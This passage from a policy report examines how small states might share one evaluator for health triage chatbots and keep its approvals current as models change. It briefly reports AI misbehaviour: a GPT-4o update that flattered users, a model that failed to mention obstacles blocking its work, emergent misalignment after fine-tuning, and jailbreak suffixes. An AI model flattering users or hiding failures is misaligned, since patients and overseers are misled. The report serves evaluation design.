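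Most small states don't test chatbots at all, so their realistic alternative to a shared evaluator is the first row of the table. Even one fallible evaluator is a large improvement on that. Sharing an evaluator can also help states notice its mistakes sooner. Suppose a fault seriously harms one patient in 20,000. A country whose clinics see 20,000 patients a year would have about one case a year, which doctors might put down to bad luck. Thirty such countries would have about thirty cases a year, but the pattern would be visible only if they reported them to the same place.

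### One evaluator or several?

Some wealthy countries outside larger blocs face a similar choice with medical devices. *The challenges of regulatory pluralism* (Gillner, Blankart and colleagues, 2024) compares following one large foreign regulator with accepting approvals from any of several, which it calls regulatory pluralism. Switzerland and Britain both moved towards pluralism after losing their places in the EU's system.

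Accepting approvals from several regulators protects a country when one of them runs into trouble. After the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, it had too few certification bodies to handle the applications. A country that also accepted American approvals would have suffered less. More routes to market can also bring in more suppliers and increase competition.

But manufacturers can choose whichever regulator asks for the least, a problem that Gillner and colleagues call regulatory escape. One American route clears a device if the company shows that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, and some chains of such comparisons go back to products from the 1960s or to products that manufacturers later recalled. As the last row of the table shows, two evaluators that each miss a fault 5% of the time will let it through 9.75% of the time if a pass from either is enough. A second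 evaluator makes the ministries safer only if they require a pass from both.

Requiring both evaluators to pass a chatbot would also keep out more good ones. If each evaluator wrongly fails 10% of good chatbots, independently of the other, requiring both passes would reject 19% of them, compared with 1% if one pass is enough. A village clinic far from any nurse might be harmed more by going without a chatbot than by occasionally getting a bad one. Gillner and colleagues also see a possible benefit in regulatory escape, since countries could learn from it whether stricter rules make patients safer.

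Under pluralism, officials also have to understand several sets of rules, and a small country has less influence over each of them. When Switzerland lost its place in the EU's system for devices, it also lost its seat in the group that writes guidance on the rules. If it accepts approvals from several regulators, each regulator can refer Swiss complaints to another. Gillner and colleagues prefer that regulators share the work, as Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain do when they review some medicines together in the Access Consortium.

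In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) opposes a single central body for AI, pointing out that no one institution runs the internet. After a self-spreading program disrupted much of it in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident-response teams, and from 1990 an international forum connected them. He wants AI evaluators to grow the same way, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a risk in a local language that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

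The comparison works best for problems that appear where people use a system. An incident team can inspect its own network without permission, but an evaluator needs a developer's cooperation to see much of a closed model, and a developer won't want to cooperate with fifty institutes. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and that not every country needs a laboratory for frontier models. His network would also have trouble reaching the smallest states if each member had to pay for its own experts, the cost that pooling is meant to reduce.

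A reasonable compromise for thirty small states would be one main evaluator, a second one with different methods, and local reports from every member. Under the illustrative cost model, repeating all the common tests would add $5 million per model and raise each state's share from about $0.47 million to $0.63 million. Repeating a random tenth of them would add about $0.5 million in total. That would catch fewer faults, but a developer or a careless tester would never know in advance which tests would be repeated.

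### Making capture harder

An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives some evidence on how to choose and pay evaluators. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

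A shared AI evaluator could copy most of this. Developers would pay a standard fee into a common fund before testing, and the scheme would choose the lead tester by lot from people with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Only a handful of people might be eligible to test frontier models, so the lottery would be more useful for triage chatbots, where many doctors and engineers could take part.

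Mixed funding would protect the evaluator if it lost one source. The pool might limit any government, foundation or company to a fifth of the budget and keep a year's costs in reserve. WHO's department might have kept more of its staff in 2025 if it had held such a reserve. A cap on each donor's share is hard to keep when money is short, because turning down a large donor could mean testing fewer products.

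Testers who disagree with a verdict should be able to publish their reasons beside it. If two of five testers thought the emergency cases were too easy, a ministry would learn much more from their reasons than from a bare pass. Published dissent would also make it harder for a manager to overrule specialists quietly, as happened at the FAA. Details that might help an attacker could stay in the confidential file.

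Developers should be able to appeal when their product fails, since the evaluator may have made a mistake. Ministries, doctors and patients' groups should be able to appeal against a pass too, since otherwise all the appeals would come from people who want the evaluator to be more lenient. People who took no part in the first assessment should hear the appeal, and a product the evaluator judged unsafe should stay off the list until they decide.

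Finally, a relying state needs the right to deviate from the evaluator's verdict. *Reliance into Action* notes that WHO's definition of reliance already includes this right. *Trust Beyond Borders* raises concerns about reliance that runs only one way, as it often does between poorer countries and European regulators. An evaluator that gets no feedback on its reports may repeat the same mistake for years. Malawi already has to explain to WHO any departure from WHO's findings on a medicine. If five of the thirty ministries refused a chatbot that the evaluator had passed, and all five cited the same missed symptom, the evaluator would have a good reason to test the chatbot again.

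## How does an approval go out of date?

Even if a shared evaluator tests a chatbot correctly, its approval can be misleading for thirty ministries a few months later, because the chatbot in their clinics may no longer be the version the evaluator tested. Medicines also change after approval, but more slowly and usually with notice.

### How a listed medicine changes

The company that makes the rifampicin tablet may later find a cheaper supplier for the active ingredient, replace an old machine or move production to a larger factory. WHO's *Variations to FPPs* (finished pharmaceutical products, such as packaged tablets) treats such changes as a normal part of a medicine's life. WHO's *Variations to prequalified multisource (generic) finished pharmaceutical products* (2016) divides them into four classes. The more a change could affect the tablet's quality, safety or effectiveness, the more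 control WHO has before the company goes ahead.

| Class of change | When the company can make it | WHO's first review |
|---|---|---|
| Annual notification | At once, if it tells WHO within 12 months | Normally just an acknowledgement |
| Immediate notification | At once, if it tells WHO straight afterwards | 45 days to object |
| Minor variation | After 60 days, if WHO hasn't raised any questions | 60 days |
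| Major variation | Only after WHO accepts it in writing | 90 days |

If WHO rejects a change the company has already made, the company must reverse it and work out whether anything is wrong with the tablets it has supplied.

WHO also reviews the tablet's quality five years after listing it, or sooner if needed, according to its *Requalification of FPPs*. It checks that the tablet meets current standards and that the company has made it consistently. This review applies only to medicines that went through WHO's full assessment. Five years would be far too long for a chatbot. ChatGPT is four years old, so even its first version wouldn't be due for requalification yet.

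Malawi's registration can come to differ from WHO's listing. If WHO accepts a new supplier for the active ingredient, and Malawi's rules require approval for that change, the company has 30 days to submit it in Malawi too. WHO shares its own assessment of the change, and if Malawi doesn't object within 30 days, WHO assumes it agrees. WHO's records could therefore look up to date for a country where nobody has read the file.

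If Malawi refuses the new supplier, the tablet registered there is no longer the same as the prequalified one. The same thing happens if the company gets a change approved in Malawi without submitting it to WHO. In either case, WHO takes the tablet off its list of registered medicines, as it would for a different shelf life, and publishes the reason. It also tells the other participating regulators that registered the tablet about the difference.

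### How long one change takes

*Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024) reports data on 146,550 approvals that 18 large drug companies received from 2019 to 2021 for changes to approved products. About 28% took more than six months, the time WHO recommends for major changes to vaccines. Only one of 156 countries approved every change within six months, and in 33 countries more than half took longer. Getting a single change approved everywhere usually takes three to five years.

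In the meantime the company has to make the old and new versions side by side. Vinther and colleagues report that one manufacturer made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 different versions in a single year. They speak for the companies' heads of quality, who want regulators to require approval for fewer changes. An informal survey of vaccine makers supports their case, because it found that regulators had approved more than 99% of the changes. But companies might propose worse changes if they knew that nobody would check.

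Some small states approve manufacturing changes years after the first country does. Harris, Vanhooren and colleagues (2023) studied Pfizer's manufacturing changes in 97 countries in *An Evaluation of Postapproval CMC Change Timelines*. They measured the time from the first approval anywhere in the world until each country had approved 90% of the changes. Botswana took 51 months, Jamaica 48, Curaçao 37 and Namibia 36, though Botswana's figure comes from only 14 approvals. Some of the delay occurs before Pfizer applies. Some regulators cause delays by asking for more than a year of data on how long the product keeps, or by refusing to consider one change while they are reviewing another.

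A slow approval can leave a country without a medicine. *Expanding global access to essential medicines* points out that shortages occur when a company has stopped making the version a country still authorises. An AI developer could cause the same problem by retiring the approved version of a model.

Regulators can approve changes faster by relying on each other's reviews. By July 2026, companies had started 48 pilots in which more than 100 regulators could use the European Medicines Agency's reviews. Early results in the agency's *Reliance for post-authorisation changes pilots* show that 80% of changes were approved in half the usual time. *Worldwide Regulatory Reliance* (Ban, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 21 regulators in which 55% finished within six months, but the slowest took 16 months.

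These regulators had volunteered, so others might do worse. When Roche invited 84 regulators to join a similar pilot, 48 agreed. *Unleashing the Power of Reliance for Post-Approval Changes* (Mangia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Albania, Bolivia, Iraq, North Macedonia and South Africa didn't have the resources to take part. Each further change would need more staff time.

An AI approval can go out of date in four ways:

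- the developer changes the model;
- a company that runs the model for others serves a different or compressed version under the same name;
- a user trains the model further or changes the software around it;
- the model stays the same, but people discover new ways to use or misuse it.

### The developer changes the model

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's usual tests and that people who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

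The GPT-4o update that made the model overly agreeable reached all users on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Within a week, people had used at least three different systems called GPT-4o. An overly agreeable model is dangerous for triage because a patient with chest pain may well suggest that it is only indigestion, and the model may agree.

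The health ministry's local firm could have avoided this update by building its chatbot on a dated version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI offers to developers and is meant to keep unchanged. But once OpenAI withdraws that version, the firm has to move to a newer model, which may be worse in some respects.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, and that the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A triage chatbot with this fault might give advice without telling anyone that it couldn't open the patient's record.

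OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The local firm's chatbot wouldn't have such instructions unless the firm wrote its own. An evaluator that tested the model only inside Codex could therefore miss a fault that patients would encounter.

A company can also change how a product behaves without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

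### A different model under the same name

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they didn't develop. Such a provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one the customer is paying for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing Llama 3.1 405B with the 70B version, which has about a sixth as many parameters. The provider could also run a compressed copy, which stores the parameters less precisely and so needs less computing power. Because the customer usually sees only the model's text output, either substitution is hard to notice.

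Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by checking 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages from successive days and counted only large jumps.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or a little under one per service per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 services. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. Two of the providers they contacted declined to share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

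An hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the text. It finds prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so even a small change to the model can change which one it gives.

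A provider might also use the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The auditor sends 200 requests, then uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, which can make all the answers more or less surprising together. The test corrects for this shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

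When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But in one combination the test never detected the substitute, which was an earlier release of the same model. The test also treats some compressed copies as legitimate, and it requires the model's parameters, so the ministry couldn't use it on a closed model. An audit costs less than 16 cents in access fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

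The risk is probably greatest in countries where people can't easily buy access from the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) audited 24 services, made up of the same eight models from each of three unofficial resellers. They asked each service a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven services (46%) failed this identity check. Two of the three services sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4, a small open-weight model from China.

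The researchers also tested their methods on services whose real model they knew. The identity check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. A second method, which compares the overall pattern of answers from two services, wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. It can miss a substitute whose answers read much like the original's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that identity checks can also miss compressed copies.

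A service can pass the identity check and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. The cause might be a setting, such as a limit on how long the model may reason, or something the identity check can't detect. A ministry that relied on this check alone could have bought a chatbot that got more than half of the exam questions wrong.

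An evaluator that tested a model through a reseller could also underestimate its risks. Under an attack that scrambles the letters of a harmful request, Google's service scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67.

### The user changes the system

The local firm might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, such as past clinic conversations. This can weaken the model's safeguards even if the examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 6% to about 32%.

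Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class.

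Both experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may hold up better. But a small difference in the training examples decided whether the model became dangerous, so the firm couldn't safely assume that its own examples were harmless. An outside check might also fail to reveal that the firm had fine-tuned the model. One common way of fine-tuning, which takes little computing power, changes a model so slightly that all three methods Chauvin and colleagues compared had trouble detecting it.

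The firm will also put the model in a scaffold, the surrounding software (such as instructions, tools and memory) that turns it into a working system. A scaffold can greatly change what a model can do. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

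An evaluator that tests a model's hacking ability only in a standard scaffold could similarly underestimate what a skilled user would achieve with a better one. A scaffold can also make a chatbot safer or more dangerous for patients. A tool that looks up drug doses might prevent mistakes, while memory carried over from one patient to the next might cause them. If the firm added either after the evaluation, the ministry would be using a system that nobody had tested.

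### The model stays the same

Even if the ministry kept its own copy of an open-weight model and never updated it or the scaffold, the approval could go out of date as people learned more about what the model can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to their prompts. An evaluator that had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated it.

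People also discover new attacks. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open-weight models to find strings of apparent nonsense that often made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. By trying several strings, they got GPT-4 to comply with about half of their requests, while Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with about 2%. Evaluators who tested GPT-4 before its release couldn't have included these strings, because nobody had found them yet.

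A medicine can also gain a new use without changing, but the company has to ask regulators before selling it for that use. In a pilot for a cancer medicine, 15 of 19 countries approved a new use within about eight months, and Oman took one week instead of the usual eight months, according to *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*. But people can start using a chatbot for something new without asking anyone. A nurse might start asking the triage chatbot about drug doses because its answers seem right, even though the evaluator tested only its triage advice.

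The patients may change too. If a new disease with unfamiliar symptoms reached the clinics, the chatbot could miss more emergencies than it did in the evaluation, even if no one had changed it. Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko (2025), in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, argue that an AI model's performance is less fixed than a drug's because it depends heavily on the data the model receives and the conditions of use. Darko heads the African Medicines Agency, the kind of body that might run a shared scheme.

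### What the approval would have to name

WHO's sameness condition for diagnostic tests is closer to what an AI scheme would need than the one for tablets. According to *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*, a test must keep the same name, regulatory version, product codes, manufacturing site, design, components, instructions and intended use.

An approval that named only "GPT-4o" or "Gemini 2.5 Flash" would cover many different products. An approval for the triage chatbot would have to name at least four things.

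| Part of the product | What the approval could record | A change it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version, any fine-tuning or compression, and the company that runs it | The provider switches to a compressed copy |
| Settings | How random the answers may be, how long the model may reason and how long its answers may be | The firm shortens the reasoning to save money |
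| Safeguards | The filters, and the rule that a nurse checks everyone the chatbot would send home | The clinic drops the nurse's check |
| Scaffold | The instructions, the tools, the memory and the records the chatbot can read | The firm adds a tool that suggests drug doses |

Mateen and colleagues suggest a digital certificate tied to the model's version number or its cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code almost certainly changes. This would work well for an open-weight model on the ministry's own computers. The firm could calculate another hash for its instructions and settings. But the ministry doesn't have a closed model's file, so it would have to trust the developer or provider to report the version correctly and check from time to time whether the answers had changed.

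The approval would also need a named use and a date. Without the named use, the nurse who asks about doses might think the approval covers dosing questions. The date would let ministries see that evaluators couldn't have tested for attacks discovered after it. WHO attaches a similar warning to its own list. Its *General Information* says WHO considers that the products met its requirements when they were evaluated, but can't guarantee that they will continue to meet them.

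An approval this exact would be easy to check but would quickly stop matching the chatbot in use. If the firm fixed a security hole in the scaffold, the repaired chatbot would no longer be the approved product, and a ministry that insisted on an exact match could end up keeping the hole. Mateen and colleagues see the same problem with a fixed WHO listing, because some regulators now let companies agree certain updates with them in advance, and the version in a country's clinics would then differ from the listed one.

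## How could approval keep up with models that change every few weeks?

Suppose the shared evaluator needs *T* weeks to assess each version of a model, and the developer replaces each version after *U* weeks. Even if every version passes and testing starts on release day, the newest version has an approval for at most

1 − *T*/*U*

of the time. If *T* is as long as *U*, the newest version never has one.

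With six weeks of testing and a new version every eight weeks, the share is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. A one-week retest would raise it to 87.5%. For a medicine that stays the same for ten years, a 90-day review gives about 97.5%. The time ministries take to make their own decisions also counts towards *T*. If they need a week after a one-week retest, the share falls to 75%.

A health ministry doesn't have to use the newest version, though. If the developer keeps old versions available, the clinics can run the last approved version of the triage chatbot while the evaluator tests the next one. With the same six-week and eight-week figures, the clinics would always have an approved chatbot, but its model would be between 6 and 14 weeks old.

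A government could instead forbid the release of each version until testing ends. The newest version on sale would then always be approved, but everyone would wait six weeks for it. In thirty countries with 200 emergencies a year each, about 700 emergencies would reach the clinics during those six weeks. With illustrative miss rates of 4% for the old version and 3% for the new one, the wait would add about seven missed emergencies. If the new version missed 6% instead, the wait would prevent about 14. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often updates make a chatbot worse, and there don't seem to be good figures on that. Waiting can also delay a security fix. A government ban would also affect people who use the model for translation or homework, so a pool of health ministries would do better to hold back updates only in its own clinics.

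Most updates therefore need a much shorter test than the first version did. Regulators of vaccines, medical software and security products have each found a way to shorten their tests for updates.

### Influenza vaccines

Influenza viruses evolve so quickly that last year's vaccine may protect people poorly. WHO recommends new strains twice a year, usually in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. FDA's *Recommendations for the Strain Composition of Influenza Virus Vaccines* (2026) describes the network of 165 institutions in 135 countries behind this choice. On 27 February 2026 WHO recommended replacing all three strains in the northern vaccine, and the FDA issued its own recommendations two weeks later, according to CDC's *2026-2027 Flu Season*.

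Manufacturers in the EU then apply to change the strains in their vaccines. Under its *Guideline on influenza vaccines* (2015), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has 45 days to give an opinion or ask for more data, and another 10 days once the data arrive. The manufacturer has to show, for example, that its process inactivates the new virus and that its first batches meet the specifications, but it doesn't normally have to run a clinical trial.

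EMA used to require a small trial of seasonal flu vaccines every year. It dropped this requirement from the 2015–2016 season because the trials revealed too little about how safe or effective the vaccines would be, according to its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Note for guidance on harmonisation* (2014). Millions of people had used these vaccines safely for many years, and the manufacturing process hardly changed from year to year. EMA instead asked for studies of how well each vaccine worked in use and for closer monitoring of side effects. By June 2025 it considered its ordinary monitoring good enough and declared the special safety guidance obsolete, according to its *Interim guidance on enhanced safety surveillance for seasonal influenza vaccines*.

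A company can use the fast route only to change strains, and must send any other change through a different procedure. For live-virus vaccines, EMA normally waives a test for nervous system damage, but requires it if the new strain belongs to an unfamiliar subtype. According to the FDA, its advisers discussed adding a second H3N2 strain to future vaccines and acknowledged that such a product would be difficult to license.

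EMA also prepares for pandemics by approving a vaccine that contains a stand-in strain. When a pandemic begins, the company replaces the stand-in with the pandemic strain and EMA reviews the change quickly. In exceptional cases, EMA may accept missing data, but it sets a deadline for supplying them. An AI evaluator could similarly assess the chatbot's instructions, filters and clinic procedures with one model, then check only the new model when the firm switches models.

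That would work only if the rest of the chatbot behaved the same way with the new model. Flu regulators can skip most tests because the change affects one known part of the vaccine and decades of use suggest that changing this part is safe. Retraining a model can change any of its behaviour. One OpenAI update, for example, made GPT-4o flatter users. An AI evaluator could build up its own evidence by publishing test results from before and after every update. After a few hundred updates, it would have some idea which kinds needed only a light check.

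Even the vaccine route depends on continued political support. The Alliance for Aging Research, an American advocacy group, objected in its *VRBPAC Written Comments* (2026) to reports that US officials might require placebo trials for every vaccine, including annual strain updates. It warned that such a requirement could disrupt preparations for the 2026–2027 season.

### Change plans agreed in advance

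A company that sells software for reading scans may want to retrain it on new scans several times a year. Under a 2022 US law, the FDA can approve a plan for such changes along with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. As long as it follows the plan, it doesn't need to apply again for those changes.

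The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes and won't approve a general promise to improve the product, according to Baumhardt (2025) in *Small Change*. Mondaq's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists the types of change the agency expects: improvements in measured performance, compatibility with new sources of data (such as another make of scanner), and certain changes in how people use the device.

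The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) limits these plans to changes within the product's original intended use. The company should set numerical pass criteria beforehand and have a way to stop the release of any change that fails them. It should also assess the effects of the changes, separately and together, and explain how it will tell users about the changes. It will probably need new permission to revise the plan.

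The local firm could write a plan like this for its own part of the chatbot. The evaluator might let the firm reword questions and add newly recognised symptoms, provided the chatbot still missed no more than 5% of emergencies and sent no more than 20% of other patients to a hospital. Advice on drug doses would be a new use, so the plan would not cover it.

But the firm can't write such a plan for the American developer's model, because it doesn't control that model. The developer might struggle too, since it can't know how its next round of training will affect answers about chest pain. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health*, list the unknown effect of changing the underlying model among the problems current device regulation doesn't solve. They also point out that a language model can answer the same question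 differently each time, so the evaluator would have to run each case more than once.

A plan could avoid this by specifying the tests instead of the change. The firm could then move to any later version of the model that passed the evaluator's retest. This is much looser than the FDA expects, so the retest would need to be broad.

Every relying state would also have to accept the plan. IMDRF warns that some regulators may not accept such plans and that differences between countries could complicate companies' reliance strategies. If one ministry accepted the plan while its neighbour required an application for every change, the two countries would soon have different versions of the same chatbot.

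### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of computer products such as firewalls. A company states what its product protects against, a laboratory tests those claims, and a national authority issues a certificate. Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates.

The arrangement is unusually convenient for small states because a member can accept certificates without issuing any. It had 36 members in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Qatar began issuing certificates in March 2023, bringing the number of issuing authorities to 18. Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined only to accept certificates.

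Members can also change roles. Singapore left in 2015 because it lacked the resources to run its programme properly, came back a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and New Zealand in 2021, but both still accept them. A pool of health ministries could let members switch roles in the same way, so that a country that lost its two AI testers wouldn't have to leave. But if too many members stopped testing, the others would depend on a few evaluators. The pool could also face the problems that led Britain to stop, where few companies wanted certificates and the cybersecurity agency thought that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security overall.

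A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), written by the arrangement's development board, sets out how to handle later versions. The developer analyses how a change affects the evidence behind the certificate, and the authority that issued the certificate decides whether the effect is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report on the change, usually without any new laboratory tests. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing whatever earlier results still apply. Even a small change, such as a bug fix, can count as major, because a few altered lines of code can weaken the whole product.

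This maintenance procedure doesn't check whether a product can resist attacks discovered since it was certified. For that, the company can ask the laboratory to reassess the unchanged product. If the product passes and the company publishes the report, the certificate lasts longer. If it fails and the company keeps the report private, the authority moves the certificate to an archive. Under Japan's version of the rules, a company that asks for a private report can't later decide to publish it, according to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* (2025). So the company can't wait for a passing result before choosing to publish and extend its certificate.

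Certificates stay on the main list for five years. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* says that maintenance doesn't extend this period, so a company can't use small updates to keep an old evaluation current indefinitely.

Before September 2014 the members recognised certificates up to level 4 of a seven-level scale of how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The new arrangement covers only levels 1 and 2, unless the laboratory followed a shared set of requirements that companies, laboratories and governments wrote together for that type of product, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. The members wanted comparable and reproducible results without long delays or high costs, and they allowed three years for the old rules to expire.

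The change suggests that AI evaluators should begin with shared tests for particular uses, such as triage. If evaluators in different countries used the same 1,500 emergency cases with agreed answers, their results would be largely comparable. Without a shared test, two institutes might each examine a model deeply and still produce results that a third country couldn't compare.

Common Criteria also depends on whether a developer can work out which evidence a change affects. With a firewall, an engineer can often trace a new function to the parts of the design that use it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a retrained language model, so an evaluator couldn't accept the developer's analysis in place of a test.

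| Precedent | What makes a quick check reasonable | Why general-purpose AI may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccines | Only the strain changes, and regulators have decades of experience with such changes | Retraining can change any behaviour, and there is no comparable record |
| FDA change plans | The company knows what it will change and controls the product | The local firm doesn't control the model, and the developer can't predict all the effects |
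| Common Criteria | The developer can trace a change to the evidence it affects | Researchers can't reliably trace retraining to particular answers |

### Which changes are significant?

A significant change is one large enough to require a new assessment. The EU has two rules that might help define it, one for models and one for products.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

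This rule is easy to apply, but it determines who has legal duties, not whether old test results still hold. The fine-tuning that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards used far less than a third of the computing power needed to train the original model, so a health ministry that used the EU threshold would miss changes that could endanger patients.

The AI Act's rule for high-risk products is closer to what the ministry needs. Under that rule, a change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the product's purpose. Like the FDA, the EU lets a provider plan some changes in advance for a system that keeps learning. But someone still has to judge whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and with a language model that usually requires a test.

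The evaluator could combine a list of changes with a test of the results.

| Change to the triage chatbot | What the evaluator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The firm corrects spelling or replaces a server with an identical one | Reruns old cases automatically | One day |
| The developer updates the same model, or the firm rewords the instructions | Short retest | One week |
| The firm switches to a new generation of model or trains it further | Full assessment | Six weeks |
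| The firm adds a use, language, patient group, tool or memory, or weakens a safeguard | Full assessment, reusing results that still apply | Up to six weeks |

The list can't be the only criterion, because a developer can call a completely different model a minor update. If a short retest finds a large change in the chatbot's advice, the evaluator should do a full assessment whatever the developer calls the update. For an urgent security repair, the developer could make the change at once and have the chatbot retested afterwards, much as WHO lets drug companies make some changes before it reviews them.

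### From first assessment to suspension

The first full assessment provides a baseline for later versions. The evaluator tests the model on 1,500 emergency cases and about as many ordinary ones, tries to get past its safeguards, and records the model version, settings, safeguards and scaffold. It also keeps every answer to see which advice changes in the next version.

A computer can rerun the old cases in hours, because the chatbot can make only three recommendations, which are easy to check automatically. The retest takes a week because people have to write new cases, try recently discovered attacks and read some of the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. A few doctors should therefore spend part of the week talking freely to the chatbot,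 and the evaluator should be able to delay approval if the doctors notice something odd that no test measures.

Suppose a retest includes 300 new emergencies, and the evaluator orders a full assessment if the chatbot misses 18 or more. If the chatbot's true miss rate is still 4%, there is about a 6% chance of an unnecessary full assessment. If the rate has doubled to 8%, the retest triggers a full assessment about nine times in ten. But if the rate has risen only to 5%, it does so only about a quarter of the time. Short retests can catch serious faults quickly, but the evaluator needs larger tests to catch a gradual decline.

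Each approval should expire automatically, perhaps after six months, or earlier if the developer stops offering that version. The five years that Common Criteria allows would be far too long. The EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so a similar period for approvals seems reasonable. Automatic expiry means an old approval won't stay in place because a busy evaluator forgot about it. It also gives the developer a reason to apply for a new test against recent attacks even if the chatbot hasn't changed. If the evaluator causes a delay, it could grant one short extension so that a village clinic doesn't lose a useful chatbot in the meantime.

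Between tests, the evaluator has to check that the clinics are getting the model it assessed, using the file's hash for an open-weight model and the pattern of answers for a closed one. Zhang and colleagues' identity check wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, a daily check of one chatbot's answers would raise about eleven false alarms a year. Repeating the check with new questions after each alarm would reduce this to about one every three years, if the errors were independent. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check and contact the provider before telling anyone to stop using the chatbot.

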